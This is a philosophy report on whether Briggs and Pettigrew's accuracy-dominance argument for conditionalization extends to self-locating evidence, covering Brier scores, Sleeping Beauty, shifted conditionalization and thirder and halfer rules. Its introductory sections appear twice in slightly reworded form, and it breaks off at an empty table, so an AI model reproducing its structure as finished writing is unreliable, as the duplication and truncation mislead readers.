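# Does Briggs and Pettigrew's accuracy argument for conditionalization extend to self-locating evidence?

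## Accuracy, updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's degrees of belief in response to evidence. Some philosophers defend it by arguing that believers who follow it have more accurate degrees of belief. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Briggs and Pettigrew (2018) give an especially strong defense of this kind. They argue that anyone who plans to update in some other way could have been more accurate however the world turns out.

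Briggs and Pettigrew's proof concerns facts that don't vary with time, place or person, such as how a coin landed. But people often learn self-locating facts, such as what time it is, where they are, or occasionally even who they are, and it is not obvious that the argument extends to this kind of evidence. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes up without knowing what day it is or whether she has already woken once.

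### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die but not yet looked at it. Her credence that it shows a six is 1/6, and her credence that it shows an even number is 1/2. A friend peeks and truthfully tells her that the number is even. What should her credence in a six be now?

Her old credence in a six *conditional on* an even number is her credence in both together divided by her credence in an even number, or 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. If she conditionalizes when she learns that the number is even, this becomes her new credence in a six. Two, four and six remain equally likely, her credence in anything the evidence excludes drops to 0, and her credence in the evidence itself rises to 1. It then stays at 1 through every later update by conditionalization, which is harmless for evidence about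 a die roll but awkward for evidence about what time it is, because the time changes.

### Measuring inaccuracy

Accuracy arguments need a way to score credences. The best-known measure is the Brier score, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains as squared distance from an ideal. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood. Someone with credence 1/3 that a die will show a six has an inaccuracy of (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9 if it does and (1/3)² = 1/9 if it does not. The score of a set of credences is the sum of the scores for its individual credences, and lower is better.

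Why square the distance? The main reason is that the Brier score is *strictly proper*: anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those very credences to be less inaccurate than any others. For a single proposition this takes one line of algebra. If my credence is p, the inaccuracy I expect from holding some credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when x = p and nowhere else. Plain unsquared distance fails the test. With credence 1/3 in a six, I would expect an unsquared penalty of 4/9 from keeping my 1/3 and only 1/3 from switching to 0, so the measure would reward me for abandoning a perfectly sensible opinion. Other measures besides the Brier score are strictly proper too, and the accuracy arguments do not depend on choosing it in particular.

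### Expecting to do best, and avoiding dominance

There are two different ways to use an accuracy measure to argue for a rule. The first is to ask which option a believer should expect to be most accurate, judging by her own credences. Greaves and Wallace (2006) did this for updating in *Justifying conditionalisation*. They used a believer's prior, meaning her credences before the evidence arrives, to compare the plans she might make for responding to that evidence. They proved that, under suitable conditions on the measure, conditionalizing is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy.

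The alternative is to look for *dominance*, which requires no prior. One option strongly dominates another if it is less inaccurate in every possible state of the world. It weakly dominates if it is never more inaccurate and is less inaccurate in at least one state. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. Her Brier score is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each would have scored 0.5 either way, so they strongly dominate hers, and we can fault her credences without any view on how likely rain is. More generally, with a suitable strictly proper measure, every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability is strongly dominated by some probability function, and no probability function is even weakly dominated.

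Pettigrew and Briggs wanted an argument of this second sort for conditionalization, and they had two reasons.

The first concerns what kind of mistake a non-conditionalizer makes. Philosophers have often claimed that failing to conditionalize is a kind of inconsistency over time, like holding contradictory beliefs on different days. An argument from expected accuracy shows only that the believer is making a bad bet by her own lights, which is not inconsistent, since a bad bet can still win. It also doesn't explain why her prior should have the authority to settle the matter. A plan that guarantees needless inaccuracy looks much more like a contradiction, because no possible state of the world would vindicate it. The fault then lies in the combination of prior and plan, and she could repair it by changing either.

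Their other reason is that some decision theorists deny that rational people must maximize expected value, partly because of cases like the Allais paradox, where many people's choices among gambles show a caution about risk that expected-utility theory cannot accommodate. Someone who accepts an alternative, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, can grant all the mathematics in Greaves and Wallace without accepting its conclusion. Dominance is much harder to reject, at least where the choice of option does not affect which state obtains.

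I find the second reason more secure than the first. A skeptic can still say that only accuracy at each moment matters, and that a poor total across two moments is bad luck, not inconsistency. Briggs and Pettigrew admit they do not know how to settle that dispute.

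## Accuracy, updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's degrees of belief in response to new evidence. Some defenses of it appeal to accuracy, claiming that a believer who updates by this rule does better at getting close to the truth. Briggs and Pettigrew (2018) gave an especially strong defense of this kind in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. They argued that anyone who plans to update in some other way could have been more accurate however the world turns out.

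Briggs and Pettigrew's proof concerns facts that do not change, such as how a coin landed. But much of what people learn is self-locating, such as what time it is, where they are or, occasionally, who they are. It is not obvious that the argument extends to this kind of evidence. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes up without knowing what day it is or whether she has already woken once.

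### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die and not yet looked at it. Her credence is 1/6 that it shows a six and 1/2 that it shows an even number. A friend peeks and tells her, truthfully, that the number is even. What should her credence in a six be now?

Her old credence in a six *conditional on* an even number is her credence in both together divided by her credence in an even number, which is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditionalizing means making that old conditional credence her new credence in a six. Two, four and six remain equally likely, and her credence in anything incompatible with the evidence drops to 0. Her credence in the evidence itself rises to 1 and stays there through every later update. This is harmless for evidence about a die roll, but it causes difficulty for evidence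 about what time it is, which can stop being true.

### Measuring inaccuracy

Accuracy arguments require a way to score credences. The best-known is the Brier score, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains in terms of squared distance from an ideal. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood. Someone with credence 1/3 that a die will land on six therefore has an inaccuracy of (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9 if it does and (1/3)² = 1/9 if it does not. The score for a set of credences is the sum of the individual scores, and lower is better.

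Why square the distance? One good reason is that the Brier score is *strictly proper*: anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those very credences to be less inaccurate than any others. For a single proposition this takes one line of algebra. If a believer's credence is p, the inaccuracy she expects from holding some credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

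and this is smallest when x = p and nowhere else. Plain unsquared distance fails the test. A believer with credence 1/3 in a six would expect an unsquared penalty of 4/9 from keeping her 1/3 and only 1/3 from switching to 0, so she would have a reason to abandon a perfectly sensible opinion without any new evidence. The Brier score is not the only strictly proper measure, and the accuracy arguments for conditionalization do not depend on choosing it in particular.

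### Expected accuracy and dominance

One way to argue for an updating rule is to show that planning to follow it maximizes a believer's expected accuracy, judged by her prior (her credences before the evidence arrives). Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that conditionalizing is the only rule that does this, under suitable conditions on the accuracy measure.

Dominance arguments do not depend on a prior. One option strongly dominates another if it is less inaccurate in every possible state of the world, and weakly dominates it if it is never more inaccurate and sometimes less. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. Her inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score, is 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she had credence 0.5 in each, it would be 0.5 either way, so her credences are strongly dominated however likely rain is.

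Briggs and Pettigrew wanted a dominance argument for conditionalization partly because philosophers have often claimed that failing to conditionalize is a form of logical inconsistency over time. An expected accuracy argument cannot establish that. It shows only that the believer is making a bad bet by the standard of her own prior, and a bet that can still turn out well is not a contradiction. It also leaves open why her prior should settle the matter. A dominance argument shows that her prior and plan together guarantee needless inaccuracy however things turn out, which looks much more like an inconsistency. She could repair it by changing either the prior or the plan.

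They also wanted to avoid relying on expected value. Some decision theorists deny that rational people must maximize it, citing cases like the Allais paradox, where people choose among gambles with a caution about risk that expected-utility theory cannot accommodate. Such theorists can accept all of Greaves and Wallace's mathematics without accepting their conclusion. Dominance is far less controversial, at least when the choice doesn't affect which state obtains.

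A skeptic can still challenge the move from dominance to inconsistency by insisting that only accuracy at each moment matters, and that a poor total across two moments is unfortunate but nobody's fault. Briggs and Pettigrew admit that they are not sure how to settle this dispute.

Briggs and Pettigrew's argument uses evidence partitions and credal strategies. An *evidence partition* is a list of the propositions the believer might learn, exactly one of which is true in any given state. For the die it could be "even" and "odd". A *credal strategy* is a prior together with a plan for which credences to adopt on learning each member of the partition. One strategy for the die starts with 1/6 on each number and moves to 1/3 on each even number after "even" and 1/3 on each odd number after "odd". A believer who has the same prior but plans to move to 1/2 on six after learning "even" has a different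 strategy, one that does not conditionalize. Briggs and Pettigrew score the prior and the plan together, so they can find fault with the pair without assuming that the prior is right.

### Propositions about here and now

Self-locating beliefs do not fit the usual picture of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only then did he come to believe that *he* was making one. David Lewis pushed the point further by imagining two gods. Each knows every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the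 coldest, but does not know which god he is.

Lewis's remedy was to replace possible worlds with *centered worlds*, each consisting of a world, an individual and a time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. A *centered proposition* is a set of centered worlds. If "The coin lands heads" is true in a world, it is true for everyone in that world on every day. But "It is Monday" is true at some times and false at others within the same world, so two people who agree on the entire history of the universe can still disagree about whether it is Monday.

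### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, made these issues pressing with the case of Sleeping Beauty. Robert Stalnaker had given the case its name after he learned of similar examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they send her back to sleep with a drug that resets her beliefs to what they were before the experiment began. Beauty knows all of this in advance. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

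She has three possibilities to consider:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

H1 and T1 belong to different possible worlds, while T1 and T2 belong to the same world and differ only in whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 on Sunday. They disagree about what it should be when she wakes, and what it should be if the researchers then tell her that it is Monday.

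| View | Heads on waking | H1, T1, T2 on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

**Thirders.** Elga argues that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3 by considering what she should think if she learned more. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, since the two wakings feel exactly alike, so T1 and T2 deserve equal credence. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and the researchers could just as well toss it on Monday night. So H1 and T1 also deserve equal credence, and all three get 1/3. A simpler argument for the same answer is that, over many repetitions, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

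The difficulty is that Beauty's credence drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she learns nothing on waking that rules out any possible world. The drug cannot explain the drop either, because on Monday she has not yet taken it. Elga accepted this. He held that a rational person can change her credence just because her own location in time has become relevant to how the coin landed.

**Lewisian halfers.** Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no relevant evidence and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, conditionalizing raises that credence to 2/3 (1/2 divided by 3/4). She is then fairly confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, also objected that Lewis counted "it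 is Monday" as relevant evidence about the coin but gave no reason for treating "I am now awake in the experiment" differently.

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, proposed a double-halfer rule, on which Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. She first divides her credence among possible worlds, then divides each world's credence among the places she might be in it. The first division changes only when she gains or loses a world. Learning that it is Monday eliminates T2 but no world, so T1 gets all of the 1/2 assigned to Tails, and Heads stays at 1/2. More broadly, Meacham wanted to keep people's opinions about the world from changing merely because they watch time pass.

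Bostrom reached the same numbers with a different argument. He argued that a Beauty who knows that it is Monday is at a different point in her life from a Beauty who does not, so her credence after learning the day need not equal her earlier credence conditional on its being Monday. Much of his case rests on a version in which tails leads to a million further wakings. A thirder would then wake with a credence in Heads of 1 in 1,000,002. A Lewisian halfer would wake with a credence of 1/2, but would become almost certain of Heads on learning that it was Monday. Both results are hard to believe of a fair coin. But these are intuitions about an extreme case, and thirders can reply that a million extra wakings should make a large difference.

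No consensus has emerged. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) says that most published positions are thirder and that many philosophers regard the Lewisian view as coherent but implausible.

### Changing truths and repeated wakings

Sleeping Beauty combines two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The more ordinary one is that centered propositions change their truth value as time passes. Meacham gives the example of someone watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00. Conditionalization never lowers a certainty, so a minute later she would still have to be certain that it is 9:00, even though the clock reads 9:01. She also couldn't come to believe that it is 9:01, because she earlier gave that proposition credence 0. The example involves no drugs or coins, and she has forgotten nothing, so she only needs a rule that accounts for the passage of time.

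Ackermans, following Darren Bradley, calls the change in the clock-watcher's beliefs a belief *mutation* and contrasts it with belief *discovery*, which is finding out something that was already true. Beauty undergoes both. Between Sunday and Monday, "it is Sunday" goes from true to false. When the researchers later tell her that it is Monday, she learns something that was already true when she woke, and Lewisian halfers think ordinary conditionalization is fine for that step.

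Memory erasure causes a different problem. On Sunday Beauty can plan which credences to adopt on waking, but if the coin lands tails she will carry out that plan twice, on the same evidence and unable to tell the two occasions apart. The clock-watcher has only one set of credences to score at 9:01, and in Briggs and Pettigrew's proof, too, each state of the world has exactly one later set of credences. Beauty's tails world contains two, so measuring the accuracy of her strategy there requires deciding whether to add the two scores or average them.

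## What the theorem proves, and what changes when evidence is about the present time

Briggs and Pettigrew score a credal strategy by adding the inaccuracy of its plan to that of its prior, an assumption they call *Temporal Separability*. If c is the prior, a is the plan, and E is the piece of evidence that is true in state s, then the strategy's inaccuracy in s is

I_s(c, a) = I_s(c) + I_s(a_E),

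where a_E is the set of credences the plan recommends on learning E. A believer who cares less about her future accuracy can give the second term a smaller weight. The argument still works as long as both weights are positive.

Call a strategy probabilistic if its prior and all its planned credences obey the laws of probability. For any continuous, strictly proper measure that sums the scores of individual credences, Briggs and Pettigrew make three claims:

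- Claim I: some probabilistic, conditionalizing strategy weakly dominates any strategy that is not probabilistic.
- Claim II: some probabilistic, conditionalizing strategy strongly dominates any strategy that does not conditionalize.
- Claim III: no strategy whatsoever even weakly dominates a probabilistic, conditionalizing one.

Claim II is the heart of the argument, and the die gives a small example of it. Suppose a believer has credence 1/2 in "even" and 1/6 in "six", and plans to move to 1/2 in "six" if she learns "even". Conditionalizing would take her to 1/3. A rival strategy starts at 0.48 and 0.216 and moves to 0.45, which is 0.216 divided by 0.48, so the rival conditionalizes. Here are the Brier scores for just these three credences:

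| Die shows | Original strategy | Conditionalizing rival |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number | 0.278 | 0.277 |
| Two or four | 0.528 | 0.520 |
| Six | 1.194 | 1.188 |

The rival is slightly more accurate in every row. Correcting the plan alone would not have achieved this, because moving to 1/3 instead of 1/2 makes her more accurate if the die shows two or four but less accurate if it shows six. So the theorem supports the wide-scope norm that a person's prior and plan must fit together. It doesn't support the narrow-scope norm that anyone with a given prior must plan to conditionalize on that prior.

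Briggs and Pettigrew give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. She would have done better to do neither, but changing her mind need not be irrational. They still think their argument extends to a wide-scope norm on the credences people actually have at two times. Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, is more cautious, pointing out that a believer has her prior and her plan at the same time. A theorem about that pair shows what she should plan, but we need a further premise to show that she must carry the plan out.

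### Why a mismatched plan is dominated

The proof is geometric. It treats a strategy as a point whose coordinates are the prior credences, followed by the planned credences for each possible piece of evidence. Each state also gets a point, with the same coordinates as the strategy's except that the truth values in that state (1 for true, 0 for false) replace the prior credences and the planned credences the believer would adopt in that state. If we measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, the strategy's inaccuracy in a state is exactly the squared distance between the two points, because the unchanged coordinates contribute nothing.

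The *convex hull* of the state points is the set of all their weighted averages. When does the strategy's own point lie inside it? The prior has to be a weighted average of truth values, which forces the weight on each state to equal its prior credence. As for the planned credence in X after E, states where E is false contribute a_E(X) itself, and states where E is true contribute the truth value of X. So the strategy is in the hull only if

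a_E(X) = (1 − c(E)) × a_E(X) + c(X and E),

which simplifies to c(E) × a_E(X) = c(X and E). This is conditionalization.

If a strategy does not conditionalize, its point is outside the hull, and the nearest point in the hull is closer to every state point than the strategy's point is. The strategy at that nearest point is therefore less inaccurate in every state. The other measures covered by the theorem correspond to generalized distances called Bregman divergences, for which a similar fact holds.

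This shows that something dominates the strategy, but the dominating strategy may not conditionalize either, because the hull was built using parts of the old plan. In the die example, the nearest point has a planned credence of 0.463 in "six", while conditionalizing its own prior would give 0.423. Briggs and Pettigrew deal with this by constructing a transfinite sequence of better and better strategies. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, tries to avoid the sequence by treating the first dominating strategy as if it already conditionalizes, which the die example shows to be a mistake. There is an easier way to finish the proof, at least for the Brier score. We can choose, from all the strategies that do at least as well as the first dominating strategy in every state, one with the lowest inaccuracy summed over states. Nothing dominates that strategy, so it must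 conditionalize.

### Evidence with prior credence 0

Claim III is false, as Nielsen shows with a three-state counterexample. In it, a ball is red, green or blue. The believer is certain that it is not red and has credence 1/2 in each of the other colors. She will learn whether it is red. If it isn't, she plans to keep her credences. If it is, she plans to become certain that it is green.

This ridiculous plan counts as conditionalizing because c(red) is 0, so both sides of the equation c(red) × a_red(X) = c(X and red) are 0 whatever she plans. But a plan to become certain that the ball is red on learning that it is red would be equally accurate if the ball is green or blue and more accurate if it is red. In the red state, the Brier score of the planned credences, summed over all the propositions about the ball's color, falls from 4 to 0. So one conditionalizing strategy weakly dominates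 another. Briggs and Pettigrew argued that a strategy with the lowest expected inaccuracy cannot be weakly dominated, but that does not follow when the only improvement is in a state with credence 0.

The error matters because their norm forbids a dominated strategy only if it is dominated by a strategy that is not itself even weakly dominated. Nielsen offers two repairs. One is to change the norm so that the dominating strategy may be weakly dominated but not strongly dominated. The other, which seems better because it leaves the norm alone, is to require plans to assign credence 1 to any evidence received, even if its prior credence was 0. Nielsen calls such plans "Blackwell" and proves that no strategy weakly dominates one that is probabilistic, conditionalizing and Blackwell, so the argument for conditionalization works once this requirement is added.

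### Where evidence about the time breaks the proof

Evidence about the time routinely has a prior credence of 0, which is a special case for ordinary evidence. On Sunday, a person who knows what day it is has credence 0 in "it is Monday", so ordinary conditionalization does not constrain how she should respond when Monday comes. Nielsen's extra condition would make her certain that it is Monday, but she could still plan to have any credence that a coin landed heads.

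Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, uses a case like Meacham's clock-watcher, with someone in a waiting room who sees the time change from 2:30 to 2:31. If she keeps her old certainty and adds the new one, she ends up believing that it is both 2:30 and 2:31. (Strictly speaking, the usual formula for conditional credence gives no answer here, because it divides by 0.)

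Briggs and Pettigrew's proof has trouble here because it uses each state's single set of truth values to score both the prior and the plan. A person who plans on Sunday to be certain on Monday that it is Monday has an excellent plan. But if we score that certainty by Sunday's truth values, it gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. The proof would also use the wrong part of her plan, the part for evidence that is true on Sunday.

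### A dominance argument for shifted conditionalization

The natural remedy is to score each set of credences by what is true when the believer has it. Suppose that her memory is intact and that each state w she might be in before the update has exactly one successor, s(w), the state she will be in afterward. If w is "heads, and it is Sunday", s(w) might be "heads, and it is Monday". The inaccuracy of her strategy in w is then

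I_w(c, a) = I_w(c) + I_s(w)(a_E),

where E is now the evidence that is true in s(w).

The proof can be rebuilt on this basis. The adaptation is worked out here and not taken from the papers discussed. For each starting state w, replace the prior with the truth values in w, and replace the active part of the plan with the truth values in s(w). Write X⁺ for "X will be true after the update". The weight on each state is still its prior credence, but the states that now contribute truth values to a_E are those where E *will be* true, and what they contribute is whether X will be true. So a strategy is in the hull only if

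a_E(X) = (1 − c(E⁺)) × a_E(X) + c(X⁺ and E⁺),

or, more simply, c(E⁺) × a_E(X) = c(X⁺ and E⁺). This is shifted conditionalization: the new credence in X is the old credence that X would be true after the update, given that E would be true then.

The rest of the proof works as before. The fact about nearest points holds for any finite set of points, whether or not the two sets of truth values in each point match. So for any strategy that violates the shifted rule, some other strategy strongly dominates it, and choosing by lowest summed inaccuracy again gives a dominating strategy that obeys the rule. Conversely, nothing strongly dominates a probabilistic strategy that obeys the rule, because it minimizes expected inaccuracy relative to its own prior. To exclude weak dominance as well, we need a version of Nielsen's condition, which says that even for evidence that the prior rules out, the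 plan must give credence only to successor states in which that evidence is true.

For example, suppose someone with no memory problems has credence 1/2 on Sunday that a coin lands heads and plans to have credence 0.6 when she wakes on Monday, having learned only what day it is. Ordinary conditionalization permits this. But her two credences in heads have a total inaccuracy of 0.41 if the coin lands heads and 0.61 if it lands tails. Credence 0.55 on both days would have given lower totals of 0.405 and 0.605, so her strategy is strongly dominated. The shifted rule requires her to keep credence 1/2 in heads and to become certain that it is Monday.

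The rule also works for people who are unsure of the time. Suppose someone has credence 1/4 that it is 2:30 and 3/4 that it is 2:40. A bell will certainly ring at 2:31 and has a one-in-three chance of ringing at 2:41. Her credence that it will be ringing in a minute is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. If she hears it ringing a minute later, her credence that it is 2:31 should be 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2.

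Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) proves the corresponding result about expected accuracy in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He moves the old credence in each state to its successor, then applies Greaves and Wallace's reasoning to show that conditionalizing the shifted credences on the new evidence maximizes expected accuracy after the update. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz notes that Meacham had arrived at the same rule, and that following it is also the only way to avoid sequences of bets that guarantee a loss over time. But he doubts that these arguments have convinced anyone. The dominance version does not rely on expected value, but it will be no more convincing to someone who rejects all norms linking credences at different times.

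The proof depends most on the assumption that each state has *one* successor. Without it, there may be no single set of truth values to substitute for the plan, as happens when Beauty's coin lands tails and she wakes twice. Schwarz also assumes that no two states share a successor, but the dominance proof doesn't need that assumption.

### Conditioning on having learned something

Schoenfield revises conditionalization in another way. Greaves and Wallace's result requires a believer to be certain that whatever she learns will be true. Centered evidence can be true at one time and false at another, and Schoenfield argues that it must be true at the time of planning. Suppose that on Sunday I think that if the café is open today, it is probably open on holidays too. Tomorrow I may learn "the café is open today", but that will be about Monday, and being open on a Monday may be no evidence about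 holidays. So I should not plan to adopt on Monday my Sunday credence conditional on "the café is open today".

Schoenfield proves that, in general, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to condition on the proposition that one learns E, rather than on E itself. The two plans coincide when the believer is certain beforehand that she will learn E if and only if E is already true. This condition divides cases differently from Bradley's distinction between discovery and mutation. Learning on Monday that one is ill on Monday may be a discovery, but someone planning for it on Sunday can't treat "I am ill now" as her evidence.

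If a believer is sure that she will learn E exactly when E will be true, "I learn E" is equivalent to E⁺, so Schoenfield's formula and the shifted rule agree about what to condition on. But to set the new credence in X, Schoenfield's formula uses the old credence in X, while the shifted rule uses the old credence in X⁺. This makes no difference if X is something like whether a plane had enough fuel on Monday, which is the kind of question Schoenfield applies the formula to. But if we apply Schoenfield's formula to "it is 2:30", the person in the waiting room remains certain that it is 2:30 even after learning that it is 2:31.

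The reply is that the expected accuracy calculation must weight each possible score by the prior credence that the corresponding state *will be* actual when the learning is over, not that it is actual now. Those weights yield shifted conditionalization. This seems right, since the calculation scores the later credences.

Schoenfield's fuel example also raises a problem about impaired reasoning, which would arise even if the pilot always knew exactly what time it was. The pilot works out that she has enough fuel and then learns that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Under both rules, she should plan on Sunday to trust the dials and gauges, which strongly support her conclusion. One can object that an impaired pilot can't be relied on to carry out that plan, and that only plans she can carry out should be compared.

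### Evidence that may be false

Another dominance argument might come from treating "it is Monday" as false evidence, which it seems to be when evaluated on Sunday. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, extends the dominance argument to cases where a believer may become certain of something false. He pairs a prior with the set of credence functions the believer might end up with, and allows any of them to occur in any world. He proves that this combination avoids strong dominance exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible later credence functions. If each later function assigns credence 1 to a different piece of evidence, and the pieces are mutually exclusive, conditionalization follows without assuming that the evidence is true.

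As it stands, the theorem doesn't help with centered evidence, because Pettigrew still scores the earlier and later credences in the same world. Someone who keeps perfect track of time has credence 0 in "it is Monday" on Sunday and credence 1 on Monday. Her only possible later credence is 1, so her earlier credence of 0 is not a weighted average of her possible later credences. Whether "it is Monday" is scored as true on both days or false on both days, her total inaccuracy is 1, while someone who stayed at 1/2 would score 0.5. Under the theorem, she would therefore be dominated because she knows what day it is.

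The same shift fixes this. If we score the later credences in the successor state, the proof requires the prior credence that X *will be* true to be a weighted average of the possible later credences in X. Under Pettigrew's other assumptions, shifted conditionalization follows. This version also covers someone whose watch may be wrong.

Pettigrew's argument also differs from Schoenfield's approach. Suppose I know that my watch is right only nine times out of ten. If I condition on the fact that it will read 2:31, I should end up 90 percent confident that it is 2:31. Pettigrew's argument instead assumes that I will become certain of the time. It can show that my other credences should fit that certainty, but not whether I should be certain in the first place.

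## Calculating the accuracy of Sleeping Beauty's credences

The quickest way to apply Briggs and Pettigrew's theorem to Beauty is to treat her waking as a single later time at which she learns nothing surprising. On Sunday she is certain that she will wake with no memory of an earlier waking. So her evidence partition has only one member, her prior credence in it is 1, and conditionalizing on it changes nothing. If her Sunday credence in Heads is 1/2, her waking credence must also be 1/2.

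The shifted rule gives the same answer if we take Monday's waking to be the successor of Sunday. But it also makes her certain on waking that it is Monday, a position Schwarz calls "steadfast halfing". If the coin lands tails, she will wake on Tuesday with the same certainty and get the worst possible Brier score for it. The calculation omits this score because it leaves out the second tails waking.

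### Expected inaccuracy

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, calculated the expected Brier score of Beauty's waking credence in Heads. Call that credence y. If the coin lands heads, she has it once, at a cost of (1 − y)². If it lands tails, she has it twice, at a cost of y² each time. Weighting the outcomes by the coin's chances gives

- expected total inaccuracy: ½(1 − y)² + ½(2y²)
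- expected average inaccuracy: ½(1 − y)² + ½y²

| Waking credence in Heads | Expected total | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The first expression is lowest at 1/3 and the second at 1/2. These results hold for any strictly proper measure, not just the Brier score. The expected total inaccuracy is proportional to the inaccuracy that someone with credence 1/3 in Heads would expect a single credence to have, so 1/3 minimizes it. Kierland and Monton conclude that thirders and halfers are pursuing different goals, and that Beauty may rationally pursue either.

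When Beauty learns that it is Monday, only one waking in each world fits her evidence. On Kierland and Monton's approach, totalling her inaccuracy across wakings and averaging it then give the same result, so both methods recommend a credence of 1/2 in heads. Kierland and Monton reject the Lewisian halfer's 2/3 as implausible but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, turned these results into general rules. The rules start from a believer's *uncentered* credences, those only about which possible world is actual. The believer updates these by ordinary conditionalization on whatever her evidence implies about the world. Let u(W) be the resulting credence in world W, and let N(W) be the number of positions in W that she might occupy, given her evidence.

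- **Halfer Rule:** her credence in W should be u(W).
- **Thirder Rule:** her credence in W should be u(W) × N(W), divided by the sum of the same product over all worlds.

The Thirder Rule comes from minimizing expected total inaccuracy. If her credence in W is q, the expected total for that credence is

u(W)N(W)(1 − q)² + q² × (the sum of u(V)N(V) over every other world V),

which is lowest at the Thirder Rule's value. Averaging divides each world's contribution by its number of positions, so the N's cancel and the minimum moves to u(W). For Beauty the rules give 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose instead that the coin has a 3/4 chance of heads and that tails leads to three wakings. The Halfer Rule then gives 3/4, while the Thirder Rule gives 3/4 divided by (3/4 + 3/4), or 1/2.

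After Beauty learns that it is Monday, N is 1 in both worlds and both rules give a credence of 1/2, so the Halfer Rule is a rule for double halfers, not Lewisian halfers.

Neither rule determines how Beauty should divide her credence in Tails between Monday and Tuesday. Briggs suggests that supporters of either could add Elga's principle, which splits it equally. But we can get the same division by scoring her credence in "it is Monday" as well. If that credence is m, its expected average inaccuracy is

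½(1 − m)² + ½ × ½[(1 − m)² + m²],

which is lowest at 3/4. The corresponding total is lowest at 2/3. Both values split Tails evenly between the two days, because both methods count the two days equally.

Briggs also changed where the weights come from. Kierland and Monton use the coin's objective chance, but people often don't know the relevant chances, and sometimes they have information beyond the chances. If a reliable oracle tells someone that a particular carbon-14 atom will decay within three months, that person should not rely on the tiny chance that it will. Briggs therefore weights outcomes by u, and requires u to match known chances when the believer has no such extra information. This requirement is David Lewis's *Principal Principle*. It doesn't change the numbers in Beauty's case, but a dominance argument depends on it.

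### Dominance

These results concern expected inaccuracy. To get closer to Briggs and Pettigrew's argument, we need to score Beauty's Sunday and waking credences together and look for dominance. The calculations below are original to this report.

Let x be her Sunday credence in Heads and y her waking credence in Heads, and score nothing else for now.

| Scoring method | Cost if heads | Cost if tails |
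|---|---|---|
| Total | (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² | x² + 2y² |
| Average | (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² | x² + y² |

The undominated pairs are those that minimize weighted inaccuracy for some t, where Heads has weight t and Tails has weight 1 − t. Exactly one pair does this for each t, and nothing can dominate it, even weakly, because a dominating pair would have a weighted inaccuracy at least as low. Conversely, because inaccuracy is convex in x and y, any pair that is not the minimum for any t is strongly dominated by some other pair.

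With totals, the minimum is at x = t and y = t/(2 − t), so the undominated pairs are those where

y = x/(2 − x).

A Sunday credence of 1/2 goes with a waking credence of 1/3. With averages, the undominated pairs are simply those where y = x, so 1/2 goes with 1/2. Here is what happens to each side under the other's method:

| Method | Strategy (Sunday, waking) | Cost if heads | Cost if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
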